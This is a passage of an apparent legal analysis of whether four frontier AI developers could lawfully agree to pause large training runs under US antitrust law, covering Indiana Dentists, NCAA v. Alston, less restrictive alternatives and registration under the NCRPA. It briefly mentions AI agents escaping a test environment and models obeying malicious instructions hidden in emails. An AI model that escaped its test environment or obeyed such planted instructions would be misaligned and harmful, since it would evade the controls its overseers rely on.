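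The sellers in *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, a 1986 U.S. Supreme Court case, did not trust their customers to choose well. In the 1970s, dental insurers began asking for patients' X-rays so that they could pay only for the cheapest adequate treatment. Fewer than 100 Indiana dentists formed a federation that forbade its members to send the X-rays. Nearly every dental specialist around Anderson joined, so insurers there had to use more expensive checks, such as visiting the dentist's office.

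The dentists argued that insurers who relied on X-rays might refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Federal Trade Commission found no evidence of this, and a unanimous Court upheld its order. The Court held that an agreement to withhold a service that customers want needs some "countervailing procompetitive virtue", and that concern for the quality of care did not qualify. Developers would face the same objection if they justified a cap by saying that customers want more powerful models than are good for them.

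*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Ass'n* (1990) concerned private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people accused of crimes and refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that the increase had improved the defence of poor clients, but it still held the boycott illegal per se. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* cites the case after warning that no safety justification, "however compelling", is likely to save a naked restraint.

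### What the venture could claim

Under these cases, the members have to argue that their venture gives customers a better product or more of it, and they cannot argue that AI is too dangerous for competition.

Safety can be part of what customers buy. A hospital choosing a model will care whether the model leaks patients' records or follows instructions hidden in an email, and may pay more for one that does neither. Research that makes models safer in these ways improves the product, as research that makes them faster would. Stevens himself listed safety among the things that competition improves.

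The same point can also be used against a cap. Clubic reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that customers will never buy a dangerous product, so developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour. If he is right, competition is providing safety without an agreement. The members could answer that a hospital will notice leaked records but can't detect a small chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. Roger Alford, the former Justice Department official, raises a different danger, quality fixing, in which competitors agree not to improve their products. He was thinking of an agreement not to deploy safety measures, but capability is also a quality, and a plaintiff could say that the cap fixes it.

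Joint research can also produce knowledge that no member would pay for alone. Suppose the research venture's $1 billion of computing power would yield findings worth $400 million to each of its four members. No member would spend $1 billion to gain $400 million, but if the four split the cost equally, each spends $250 million and comes out $150 million ahead. A court should readily accept this kind of benefit, but it does not depend on limiting the members' training.

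Trusted testing might bring in new customers. If buyers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one, the most cautious may buy neither. An independent body's test results might reassure them where a developer's praise for its own model would not. The added sales would be a benefit in the same market that a plaintiff says the venture has harmed.

Herbert Hovenkamp, co-author of the leading antitrust treatise, supports this approach in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026). He prefers standard setting to an agreement to restrain innovation. About 600 private organisations set standards in the United States, and courts usually defer to reasonable standards. In *Eliason*, for example, a court upheld construction standards for commercial refrigerators. A manufacturer could challenge them by showing that the organisation had discriminated against it or that the conduct as a whole was "manifestly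 anticompetitive and unreasonable". Hovenkamp adds that members may agree not to deploy or use a product the organisation has identified as unsafe.

Such standards are compatible with *Professional Engineers* because customers can use them to judge quality, and companies still compete to meet them. They also need protection from the companies they govern. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that encloses electrical wiring, organised votes to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code, regardless of its merits. Hovenkamp's reasoning would support the evaluation body's test reports, and perhaps an agreement not to release a model that fails. A duty to stop training goes further, because it prevents work on a product that no customer can yet use.

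### David Lawrence's argument about output

The members' most ambitious claim, that preventing a catastrophe increases output, comes from David Lawrence. Clubic reports that he made it in a LinkedIn post in September 2026, after leaving the Justice Department. He is not known for excusing technology companies. In March, while still in office, he said that American enforcers "probably waited too long" to act against an earlier generation of internet companies, according to MLex (2026).

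Clubic gives his conclusion but not his reasoning. The natural argument is that a disaster caused by a frontier model might destroy data centres, or frighten governments into banning all large training runs, and customers would then lose many years of new models. A one-year cap that made such a disaster much less likely could increase the total number of models that developers produce over twenty years. This is a clever answer to *Professional Engineers* because it defends safety as a means to more output, which antitrust law values, instead of as a reason to accept less.

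Hovenkamp's article gives the best reply. Even if some slowdown would be good for everyone, he writes, profit-maximising competitors "cannot be trusted" to choose the right amount. They would choose the most profitable amount, which would almost certainly leave customers with much less output or innovation. Lawrence's argument might justify some cap, but it does not show that the members' cap is close to the right size.

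The engineers could also have made Lawrence's argument, claiming that their bidding ban preserved future business because collapsing bridges discourage people from building more. If a court accepted such predictions, almost any cartel in a dangerous industry could claim to be protecting its industry from long-term decline. Even if Lawrence is right about output, that alone would not make the cap ancillary.

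A better reason to distinguish AI from engineering is who bears the risk. Stevens trusted competition to improve safety because customers can choose the safer offer, but that works poorly when a customer gets all the benefit of a powerful model and bears only a tiny share of the risk. Yet a falling bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and Stevens expressly mentioned harm to the public. Developers would therefore have to persuade a court that the scale of the danger changes the rule. Hovenkamp concedes that "a sufficiently powerful threat" might overcome the courts' hostility to naked agreements, but none of these three cases gives a court a way to decide how large the danger must be.

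### Where the benefit comes from and who receives it

The American Antitrust Institute proposed two limits on cognisable benefits in its comments on possible new federal guidelines for collaborations. Both would make a cap harder to defend.

First, a benefit does not count if it arises from an anticompetitive reduction in output. A lawyer can test this by imagining that the members keep every promise except the one to stop training. They would still discover faults and publish test results, so those benefits come from the research. But they would lose the extra time they get from having no new rival models to match, so that benefit comes from the absence of competition. Some benefits come from both, as would happen if the cap freed chips for the laboratory and customers gained from the better research.

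The institute also requires the benefit to arise in the market that suffers the harm. Customers for frontier models lose when the members stop training, so the members have to show gains for those customers. If the cap prevents an attack on the power grid, people who never use AI gain too, but their gain doesn't count because they aren't customers in that market. Like Marshall in *Topco*, the institute would let legislators decide how much one group should lose for another's sake. It would apply the same-market requirement even to ancillary restraints.

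The law is less settled than the institute suggests. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), colleges defended limits on athletes' pay by claiming that fans preferred amateur sport. The Supreme Court considered that benefit, even though the athletes suffered the harm and the fans were in a different market. It noted an objection to weighing harm in one market against benefits in another, but did not rule on it because the parties had not raised it. A developer could cite the case to argue that courts should count benefits outside the harmed market. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the fans were paying to watch those same athletes, while most potential victims of an AI catastrophe have no dealings with the developers.

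The institute would let the federal agencies consider wider benefits when deciding whether to sue. It urges them not to sue if condemning a collaboration would plainly be bad economic policy, but private plaintiffs and states could still do so.

### A worked example of a small chance of catastrophe

The following stipulated figures for the research venture show how much these limits exclude. Without the venture, there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $20 trillion. Customers for frontier models would lose $1 trillion of that through the models they could no longer buy, and everyone else would lose $19 trillion. The research alone reduces the chance to 1.7%. Adding the cap reduces it to 1.5%, because freed chips improve the research and developers train fewer dangerous models. The cap costs customers $30 billion in delayed models and higher prices.

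The expected saving is the loss multiplied by the reduction in its probability. For example, cutting the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.3 percentage points is worth $3 billion.

| Source of the reduction | Reduction in the chance (percentage points) | Expected saving for customers | Expected saving for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that needs no cap | 0.30 | $3 billion | $57 billion |
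| Better research because the cap frees chips | 0.05 | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Fewer large training runs | 0.15 | $1.5 billion | $28.5 billion |
| **Total** | **0.50** | **$5 billion** | **$95 billion** |

The cap produces the benefits in the second and third rows, which total $40 billion. It costs $30 billion, so a government that counted everyone's interests would approve it for the net benefit of $10 billion.

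A court that followed the institute's two limits would instead weigh only $0.5 billion of benefits against $30 billion of harm. It would exclude the final column because those savings fall outside the market, and the third row because its savings come from reduced output. The first row would not count either, because the research produces that benefit without the cap.

If the court accepted Lawrence's argument, it would add the $1.5 billion that customers save because developers train fewer dangerous models. The cap would still leave customers $28 billion worse off. On these probabilities, it would break even for customers only if their own potential losses reached $15 trillion. Excluding third parties therefore matters far more in this example than the dispute over Lawrence's theory of output.

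A court might never weigh the harm against the benefit. The American Antitrust Institute cites a study of cases from 1977 to 2009 in which only 3% of rule-of-reason disputes reached that step. Appeals courts disagree about whether the rule of reason includes that step, and most cases end when one side fails to prove an earlier point.

### Proving the chance to a court

To prove their claimed benefit in a civil case, the members would have to persuade the court that the cap probably reduced the danger, and by enough to matter. They would not need to show that a catastrophe was likely. Courts already hear evidence about harms that may never happen, so a small probability is no reason to reject a claim automatically.

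The reduction is hard to measure. The example assumes that the cap reduces the chance by 0.2 percentage points. An expert who thought the true figure was 0.02 points would put the cap's total saving at $4 billion, while one who thought it was a full point would put it at $200 billion. The cap is a bad bargain on the first estimate and a very good one on the second. Insurers can check their estimates against thousands of fires and car crashes, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. The Hugging Face attack shows that AI agents can escape a test environment, but it is not enough to estimate how much a twelve-month cap would reduce the chance of something far worse.

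The members could more easily prove smaller improvements that customers can observe. Suppose their models followed a malicious instruction in 40 of 10,000 trials before the research and in 10 of 10,000 afterwards. Other experts could repeat the trials, and customers could testify about what the improvement was worth to them. A court could then credit a safer product without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But to defend the cap with that evidence, the members would have to show how much of the improvement they would have lost if they had continued training.

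## Less restrictive alternatives after NCAA v. Alston

Even if a court accepts that a training limit benefits competition, the plaintiff can win by showing that the members could have secured nearly all of that benefit with much less harm. This argument decided *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021), a U.S. Supreme Court case about college athletes' pay. It would also seriously threaten the research venture's cap, because the members could commit chips and researchers to the laboratory without promising to stop training.

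### Who has to prove what

At the first step of the rule of reason, the plaintiff must prove that the restraint substantially harms competition. It can do so directly, for example with evidence that prices rose or output fell, or indirectly, by showing that the defendants have enough market power to make harm likely. The American Antitrust Institute says that either kind of proof is enough. Customers suing the research venture could try both, citing ten cancelled training runs as evidence of reduced output and the members' 90% share of sales as evidence of market power.

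The defendants must then show that the restraint benefits competition. Some have argued that they only have to name a benefit. The institute replies that they have to prove the benefit and that it is not a pretext. It thinks some courts have wrongly left the plaintiff to expose a pretext at the next step.

At the third step, the burden returns to the plaintiff to identify a less restrictive alternative, meaning an arrangement that would achieve the benefit with substantially less harm to competition.

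The institute would skip the first step for many joint ventures. If a restraint would be illegal per se without its connection to a venture, the institute would presume harm and require the members to justify the restraint. It cites Judge Posner's opinion in *Sulfuric Acid*, which allowed a court to give defendants "the burden of showing that appearances are deceptive" when a practice comes close to per se illegality. The research venture's members would then have to prove their benefit before the customers had proved anything about the market. The U.S. Supreme Court has cautioned that the steps are not "a rote checklist", so judges have some freedom to adapt them.

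### The disputed fourth step

Some courts add a fourth step, in which the judge weighs the harm against the benefit. Suppose a twelve-month cap is the only way to free the chips that would improve the venture's research. In the worked example of a catastrophe, the better research was worth $0.5 billion to customers, while the cap cost them $30 billion. A court that stopped after three steps would have to uphold the cap, because the members had proved a benefit and the customers could name no other way to obtain it. The fourth step would reverse that result, because the cap's harm to customers far exceeds its benefit.

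The American Antitrust Institute urged the federal agencies in May 2026 to recognise balancing as the fourth step. It cites the leading treatise's description of balancing as the "standard methodology under the rule of reason" and traces the idea to *Chicago Board of Trade*. It also argues that three steps can leave a case unresolved, because nobody compares the restraint or its alternative with ordinary competition. The institute thinks collaborations between competitors need balancing more often than other cases, since they are more likely to combine real harm with real benefits.

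The contrary reading is that lower courts should stop after three steps because the Supreme Court listed three in both *American Express* and *Alston*. The institute answers that neither passage settled the question. In *American Express* the Court attributed the three steps to the parties, and in *Alston* it wrote only that the rule is "sometimes described" that way. Both opinions also cited cases that include balancing.

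The institute has the better argument from history, but the shorter version is easier for judges to apply because they do not have to decide whether better research justifies a year's delay in new models. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit doubted that a fourth step was wise but held that its own precedents required one. Developers who expect a lawsuit in California should therefore assume that a judge will weigh the cap's harm even if the customers fail to identify a less restrictive alternative.

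### The limits on college athletes' pay

The NCAA has about 1,100 member colleges, some of which earn large sums from sport. When the Supreme Court decided Alston, the NCAA's broadcast contract for the March Madness basketball tournament was worth $1.1 billion a year, and some football coaches earned nearly $11 million a year.

The colleges had agreed to limit what they gave the players. They could pay for tuition, accommodation, food and books, and from 2014 the NCAA let its conferences, the groups in which colleges compete, allow scholarships that covered the full cost of attendance. It restricted most other payments, with exceptions that were hard to reconcile. Special funds could help athletes with clothing, travel and insurance, with no limit per person, and some athletes had received tens of thousands of dollars above the cost of attendance. Yet a college could give only two $10,000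 awards a year to help athletes attend graduate school.

Current and former players in top-division football and basketball sued the NCAA and 11 conferences. After a ten-day trial without a jury, Judge Claudia Wilken found that the NCAA had monopsony power, the power of a dominant buyer to hold down what it pays. The best players had no comparable alternative, and colleges would have offered them more if they had been free to compete. The NCAA did not seriously dispute this.

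The NCAA's main defence was that fans value college sport partly because the players are amateurs, so the limits on pay gave viewers something different from professional sport. Wilken could find no coherent definition of amateurism in the NCAA's rules. The NCAA's only economist on consumer demand had not studied any standard measure of demand. He had interviewed people connected with the NCAA and its colleges, all chosen by the defence lawyers. The players' evidence showed that demand had grown even as the NCAA allowed new kinds of payment. Wilken accepted only that unlimited payments unrelated to education might make college sport less distinct from professional sport and drive away some viewers.

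She therefore left in place the limits on undergraduate athletic scholarships and on pay for athletic performance. She struck down the limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and payments for tutoring, the examples given in Harris County Law Library's *Upheld*. The NCAA could still define which benefits were related to education, and each conference could adopt stricter rules of its own. The Ninth Circuit's *Alston v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2020) upheld her finding that the looser rules would be "virtually as effective" in serving the NCAA's legitimate purposes.

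The Supreme Court unanimously affirmed in an opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch. The players had dropped their challenge to the limits that Wilken left in place, so the Court did not decide whether those were lawful. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that those limits also raised serious antitrust questions.

### No automatic deference for joint ventures

The NCAA had asked for a much more lenient standard than the ordinary rule of reason, arguing that it was a joint venture whose members had to cooperate to offer college sport at all. Gorsuch answered that even if this was true, the venture had monopoly power in the market for players, so courts needed to examine the effects of its rules in the usual way.

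He also refused to treat every rule as necessary just because some were. IPWatchdog (2021) quotes his observation that college basketball and football could proceed without the education-related limits and had done so: "the games go on". Customers of the four developers could similarly argue that the laboratory could continue its research while its members were training. The developers' 90% share of sales would also invite the close examination the NCAA received.

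The NCAA's educational mission did not help it either. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*, the Court noted that it had consistently refused to exempt restraints merely because they "serve uniquely important social objectives". Developers could expect the same answer if they asked a court to relax the test because they were trying to prevent a catastrophe.

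### Substantially less restrictive, but not the least restrictive

Gorsuch agreed with the NCAA that a venture does not have to use the least restrictive means of achieving its purpose, since a lawyer who studies a contract years later can nearly always think of slightly less restrictive terms. The NCAA still lost because Wilken had not held it to that standard. She had found its limits "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary", and the change she ordered was significantly, not marginally, less restrictive.

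The U.S. Supreme Court warned judges not to second-guess "degrees of reasonable necessity", a phrase from Bork's opinion in *Rothery*, because condemning a legitimate arrangement by mistake can discourage companies from forming others like it. The Court also said that because judges are not experts in economics or in the defendants' industry, they should hesitate to dictate prices and quantities in their orders and should not impose duties they cannot supervise.

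Under this guidance, customers could win by proving that the research needed no pause, because the Court agreed with Hovenkamp's treatise that abandoning a restraint that does nothing for its stated purpose is a less restrictive alternative. If the research did need a pause of about three months, customers could not win by proving that eleven weeks would have been enough, or that the threshold should have been 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations instead of 10²⁷.

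### How this differs from the ancillary test

By the third step of the rule of reason, the court has already accepted the members' showing that their training limit was ancillary to the venture. The plaintiff must then propose a specific, less restrictive alternative that would work nearly as well. The two inquiries are easy to confuse because both concern necessity and the same evidence may be relevant to each.

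A limit can therefore pass the ancillary test and still fail because a less restrictive alternative exists. A court that applied the Sixth Circuit's lenient wording might accept a twelve-month cap as ancillary, then condemn it because reserving chips and researchers would have worked almost as well.

The federal agencies once put more of this burden on the companies. Under the guidelines for competitor collaborations that they withdrew in 2024, the agencies did not count a benefit if the companies could have achieved it through "practical, significantly less restrictive means". A company asking the agencies not to sue should be ready to explain why it rejected the obvious alternatives, even though in court a plaintiff would have to raise them.

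### Six alternatives to the twelve-month cap

The research venture's cap would probably fail the Ninth Circuit's ancillary test, but suppose it reaches the third step. In the catastrophe example, the research reduced the chance of disaster by 0.35 percentage points with a cap, which freed chips for the laboratory, and by 0.30 points without one. The venture would therefore keep 86% of its research benefit with no training limit.

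The other figures in the table depend on the assumptions below. A run counts as blocked if it cannot start on its planned date.

- **Secrecy and staffing rules.** Each member supplies named researchers and reserved chips by fixed dates, and uses the others' unpublished methods only in the laboratory. All ten runs can go ahead.
- **Cap on one hazardous method.** No member lets an AI system redesign its own training. Two of the ten runs would have relied on this.
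- **Stop-on-fail rules.** The laboratory arranges independent tests, and one model fails halfway through the year. Its developer has one run still to start, and the other three developers have three between them.
- **Three-month cap.** Three runs were due to start in the first three months, when the research needs the most computing power. The cap then ends unless evidence shows that the research still needs it.

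| Training limit | Planned runs blocked, out of ten | Share of research benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve-month cap | 10 | 100% |
| No training limit | 0 | 86% |
| Secrecy and staffing rules | 0 | 97% |
| Cap on one hazardous method | 2 | 90% |
| Individual stop-on-fail rule | 1 | 88% |
| Collective stop-on-fail rule | 4 | 91% |
| Three-month cap, renewable on evidence | 3, or more if renewed | 98% |

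The secrecy and staffing rules would be enough to defeat the full cap. They block no runs and lose 3% of the research benefit, which is about 0.01 percentage points of risk. In the example, that loss is worth $0.1 billion to customers and $2 billion to everyone combined. No court has said what percentage counts as "virtually as effective", but a difference this small would fall within the uncertainty of any real estimate. The Ninth Circuit also expects an alternative not to cost significantly more, and here the members would only be reserving chips and people they had already promised.

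The three-month cap would probably defeat the pause too, since it blocks seven fewer training runs and keeps 98% of the benefit. The members could answer that the research needed the pause all year, but in that case they would have met the condition for renewal, and they would have to explain why they had not been willing to wait for the evidence.

The other rows help the customers less, but the customers need only one alternative that works. The members could reasonably argue that an alternative that loses about a tenth of the benefit is not virtually as effective. A court might also condemn the collective rule as a naked restraint, so it would be odd to recommend.

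The result depends heavily on how the court describes the benefit. In the catastrophe example, the cap reduced the risk by another 0.15 points simply because developers trained fewer dangerous models. If the court counted that reduction, the venture with its cap would reduce the risk by 0.50 points. The secrecy and staffing rules would achieve only 0.34 points, or 68% of that total, so they would no longer be a close substitute. The members therefore have good reason to define their purpose as safer AI instead of better research, although *Professional Engineers* makes that definition hard to defend.

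The members' own conduct could also be evidence that the pause was stricter than necessary. The NCAA's many exceptions made it harder to believe that college sport depended on strict limits. If the venture let one member finish a nearly complete large run and the laboratory's work did not suffer, customers would argue that the other nine runs did not have to stop either.

### Terms that would make a limit easier to defend

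A lawyer drafting a narrower limit would start with its trigger. A cap that begins on a set date stops training runs that nobody has found dangerous. Holland & Knight describe a capability checkpoint as a possible alternative. For instance, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a specified success rate would need certain alignment certifications before its developer went further. This trigger ties the restraint to evidence, but the pause will never begin if the test fails to detect the danger.

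The scope of the limit should match the reason for it. If the laboratory needs particular chips, the contract can delay the run that would have used them, and if one training method is hazardous, the contract can restrict that method. Such narrow limits are easier to evade. An inspector can estimate a run's total computation from how many chips it used and for how long, but would need much deeper access to learn which method a developer had used.

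The duration and the review date should be set together. A three-month limit could have a review in its tenth week and expire automatically unless the review found that the research still needed it. Automatic expiry makes the members justify each extension, as Justice Harlan would have required of Tucson's newspapers. But it also means a developer will spend the pause preparing to restart. If all four keep their chips and engineers ready, three months without large runs might only postpone the race.

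An independent adjudicator should decide whether the trigger has occurred and whether to renew the limit. If the members decided by vote, three of them could keep the fourth from training a better model. The adjudicator would need access to confidential work, and the members would have to accept decisions they disliked, including one to let everyone resume training when some members still thought it unsafe.

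The exit right involves the hardest trade-off. The venture might let a member leave on 60 days' notice without a fine, but end its access to the laboratory and any later findings. Losing access is easy to connect to the venture, because a member that stops contributing has no claim to what the others produce. A fine large enough to deter members from resuming training would protect the pause much better, but it would look like punishment for competing.

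If a developer stood to lose only the laboratory, it would probably give notice when it expected a large commercial lead from its next model. The other three could use the 60 days to prepare their own training runs, which would reduce the advantage of leaving first. But they would have little reason to keep waiting once a rival had announced that it would train, so a single departure could end the pause for all four.

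## Registration and agency clearance before signing

Four developers that have narrowed their training limit may still want assurance before they sign. They can prepare to register the venture under a federal statute that reduces damages, or ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whether it would sue. Both options help with joint research and testing, but much less with limits on the companies' own training.

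### What the statute gives a research venture

Congress passed a law on joint research in 1984 and extended it to joint production in the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. According to findings reprinted in the U.S. Code (2022), Congress feared that companies wrongly saw antitrust law as an obstacle to useful cooperation on new technology. The Act defines a joint venture by its purposes, which include experimenting, testing engineering techniques and prototypes, producing a product and exchanging research information. The research venture's laboratory easily fits this definition.

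Courts must judge an activity the Act covers under the rule of reason, not the per se rule, even when the plaintiff sues under a similar state law. If the venture has also registered, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times the loss. For example, if customers proved that an exchange of information in the laboratory had cost them $100 million, the members would owe that amount plus interest and legal costs, rather than $300 million. The same limit applies to claims by states. Members who win can also recover their legal fees if the lawsuit was frivolous or in bad faith.

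The U.S. Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* explains that the rule of reason and the provisions on legal fees apply automatically. Members need to register only if they want to limit damages.

### Why the training cap falls outside the Act

The research venture's members want automatic protection from the per se rule for their cap, but the Act's definitions (15 U.S.C. § 4301) list eight kinds of activity that do not count as part of a joint venture.

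Paragraph (b)(3) excludes any restriction on a member's "other research and development activities" unless it is "reasonably required to prevent misappropriation" of the venture's results or of secrets a member has contributed. This exception would cover a promise to use another member's unpublished training method only in the laboratory, but not the cap, because the cap also stops training runs that use nobody else's secrets.

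Paragraph (b)(6) is stricter because it excludes any agreement restricting production outside the venture, even if the venture needs the restriction. The Act does not define production, and a training run could count as either production or research, since engineers experiment throughout the run but their company has a model to sell at the end. If a court treated the run as production, even the promise about unpublished methods might fall outside the Act.

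The members might reply that the laboratory needs the chips and researchers the cap would free. Paragraph (b)(8) allows restrictions "reasonably required to carry out the purpose of such venture", which resembles the Ninth Circuit's test in *Aya*. But that paragraph applies "except as provided in paragraphs (2), (3), and (6)", which deal with sales, research and production. The natural reading is that a restriction on training must satisfy those stricter paragraphs.

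The Act protects companies when they perform "a contract to carry out a joint venture", but making the cap a term of that contract would not extend the protection to it, because a joint venture, as the Act defines it, "does not include any activity specified in subsection (b)". A court would apply the Act to the laboratory and ordinary antitrust law to the cap, even if one contract covered both.

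The amendments support the same conclusion. The 1984 version of the Act excluded nearly all agreements about production. When Congress extended the Act to joint production in 1993, it added paragraph (b)(6), which kept agreements about the members' separate production outside the Act.

| Term | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| The research venture chooses its own experiments | Yes |
| Its members use one another's unpublished methods only in the laboratory | Probably, if training counts as research |
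| Its members start no run above 10²⁷ operations | No |
| A failed test at the evaluation body stops training | No |
| The merged company schedules six runs instead of ten | Probably, since this is the venture's own production |
| Members promise not to train above the threshold outside the merged company | No, if training counts as production |

The merged company may use existing facilities only to produce a new product or technology, though new frontier models would probably qualify. To limit damages, it must also have its main facilities in the United States. Any foreign company that controls a member must come from a country whose antitrust rules on production ventures apply equally to American companies.

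A training limit that the Act does not cover can still be legal. The members can defend it as ancillary under ordinary case law, where courts accept more justifications than the Act allows. For example, freezing a model for three weeks of testing could satisfy *Aya*, but the Act might not cover the freeze because it protects no secrets. Holland & Knight therefore describes the statute as only partial protection for pacing agreements.

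### How to register

Any member can file for the venture by writing to both the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing the written agreement. The letter must name the venture and its members and describe the venture's nature and objectives. The filing must also include a draft notice for publication in the Federal Register and the name of someone who can approve the final wording. The published notice identifies the members and describes their planned work in general terms, and the agencies keep the rest of the filing confidential.

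The limit on damages takes effect when the agencies publish the notice or 30 days after they receive the filing, whichever comes first. If the members signed on 1 March and filed on the last day, 30 May, they might have no protection until the end of June. A customer who sued before then could still claim triple damages, so the members should have the papers ready when they sign.

They must report any change of membership within 90 days. They should also file again if the research changes, because the limit on damages covers only conduct "within the scope of a notification". A filing that described joint research into deceptive models, for instance, might not cover a later project on cyberattacks.

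The agencies can publish the registration notice without finding the venture lawful, and the members cannot use the publication in court as evidence that it is. Mentioning the cap in the filing would not bring it under the Act.

### The separate protection for standards bodies

In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to organisations that develop voluntary standards. To qualify, an organisation must be open to those affected, balance their interests, follow fair procedures, hear appeals and work by consensus. The protection covers both writing a standard and testing products against it.

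The evaluation body could qualify if customers, independent scientists and smaller developers helped write its tests, but not if the four members controlled the tests. The body would register within 90 days of starting work on a standard, sending the agencies documents showing the scope of its work.

But the protection covers only the organisation. The definition of a standards organisation excludes the companies that take part, and a note in the U.S. Code preserves the existing law for them. Congress reasoned that the organisations themselves gain nothing from an antitrust violation. The evaluation body might therefore get rule-of-reason treatment for writing and running its tests, while the four developers could still face a per se claim over their agreement to stop training.

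### What a letter from the agencies can promise

Developers can ask the Justice Department's Antitrust Division about the limit itself in advance by requesting a business review letter. They describe the proposed conduct in writing and supply the contracts and background information, and the Division may ask for more. The Division then states whether it presently intends to sue, or declines to answer.

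A favourable letter states only what the Division intends on the date of the letter, and the Division remains free to sue later. According to its rules, the Division has never brought a criminal case after a favourable letter when the company had disclosed everything. This record would matter to executives, because the Division can prosecute naked restraints as crimes.

The FTC offers advisory opinions, which also concern proposed conduct. The commissioners may answer a request themselves if the question is new or important to the public. They can later withdraw their opinion, but they will not sue a company over what it did in good faith while relying on it, provided the company disclosed all the facts and stops promptly when told of the withdrawal. Advice from FTC staff does not bind the commissioners.

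The FTC normally declines requests that it could answer only after extensive investigation, so it might decline one from the research venture's members if their case for the cap depended on the probability of a catastrophe. They would have a better chance of an answer about a three-week freeze during testing. Both agencies normally publish the request and the answer, so future plaintiffs could use an unfavourable reply against the members.

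Neither kind of answer binds a court, a state or a private plaintiff. Mondaq notes that courts may still find agency guidance persuasive. But states and private plaintiffs can sue even after the federal government decides not to. The Justice Department declined in June 2026 to challenge Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. Twelve state attorneys general sued the next month and won promises about film releases and editorial independence in a settlement, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026). A group of consumers also sued, and their case continued after the deal closed in October.

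States can also continue an antitrust case after the federal government settles. *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (Semafor, 2026) reports that several states continued a monopoly case against the ticket seller Live Nation after the Justice Department settled, and won a jury verdict in April.

Changes of leadership at the Antitrust Division add to the uncertainty. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, has run the Division temporarily since its acting head left in June 2026, and as of late November the Senate had not voted on a permanent head. The next head could disagree with a letter that Woodward approved.

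### The missing collaboration guidelines

Before asking for a letter, companies could once consult the agencies' 2000 guidelines. These had a general presumption for collaborations with up to 20% of a market and a separate one for joint research. The agencies presumed joint research lawful if at least three independent rivals had the means and incentive to do closely similar work, as ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains. The research venture's laboratory might have met that test even though its members make 90% of frontier model sales, because the test counted research rivals instead of sales. But the presumptions did not cover agreements that were illegal per se, so a naked training cap would not have qualified.

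Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current chairman, said the December 2024 withdrawal of the guidelines came "entirely out of spite and resentment" and "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to aicentral. In February 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into replacing them.

ITIF, a technology policy institute, asked the agencies to restore the 20% threshold. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that without safe harbours the agencies would waste resources on harmless collaborations, and it proposed a 25% threshold for research. Lawyers who advise companies made similar requests in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and one explained that clients find "bright lines" helpful.

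Neither threshold would help the four developers. They would gain more from guidance on particular kinds of conduct, such as testing one another's unreleased models. Anthropic has said clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Comments closed in May, and no draft appears to have followed by December.

### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

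The closest existing guidance is the agencies' 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, which said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered information such as the signatures that identify an attack and the measures that stop it, but not exchanges about prices, output, customers or business plans.

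Suppose one developer discovers an instruction that makes its AI agents break out of a test environment. Sending the instruction and a fix to its three rivals would be close to what the statement describes, and each rival could repair its own models and carry on training. But if all four agree that nobody will start a large training run until every company has installed the fix, they are also restricting output. Guidance on sharing the warning does not cover that agreement, even if the warning is the reason for it.

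Woodward said in September 2026 that the administration was considering whether to update the statement for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. An update could usefully extend it to model flaws, dangerous capabilities and incident reports. To help with a training limit, the update would have to address agreements about what companies produce, which would be a much larger change.

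### Officials and experts on an exemption

Most officials who commented on Amodei's request for a waiver rejected it. Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, The Indian Express reports. He thought the regulation would keep new competitors out and the exemption would further protect the incumbents. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further, calling the request "a ruse".

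Woodward was more welcoming. He said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", but added on 17 September that nobody had asked for one. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

Two officials from the previous administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division, told an interviewer that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law does not prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security".

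Kanter's answer is reassuring about joint research, but it does not mean that a training cap is lawful. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also saw no need for a waiver, but he was speaking about safety talks among three companies. People who agree that no exemption is necessary can still disagree about a pause, because some think the law already permits the cooperation that matters and others want it to keep prohibiting a coordinated slowdown.

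The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters or advisory opinions, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies. Another, citing *Professional Engineers*, objected to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber published the answers anonymously and without a count, so the survey shows the range of expert opinion better than it shows how common each view is.

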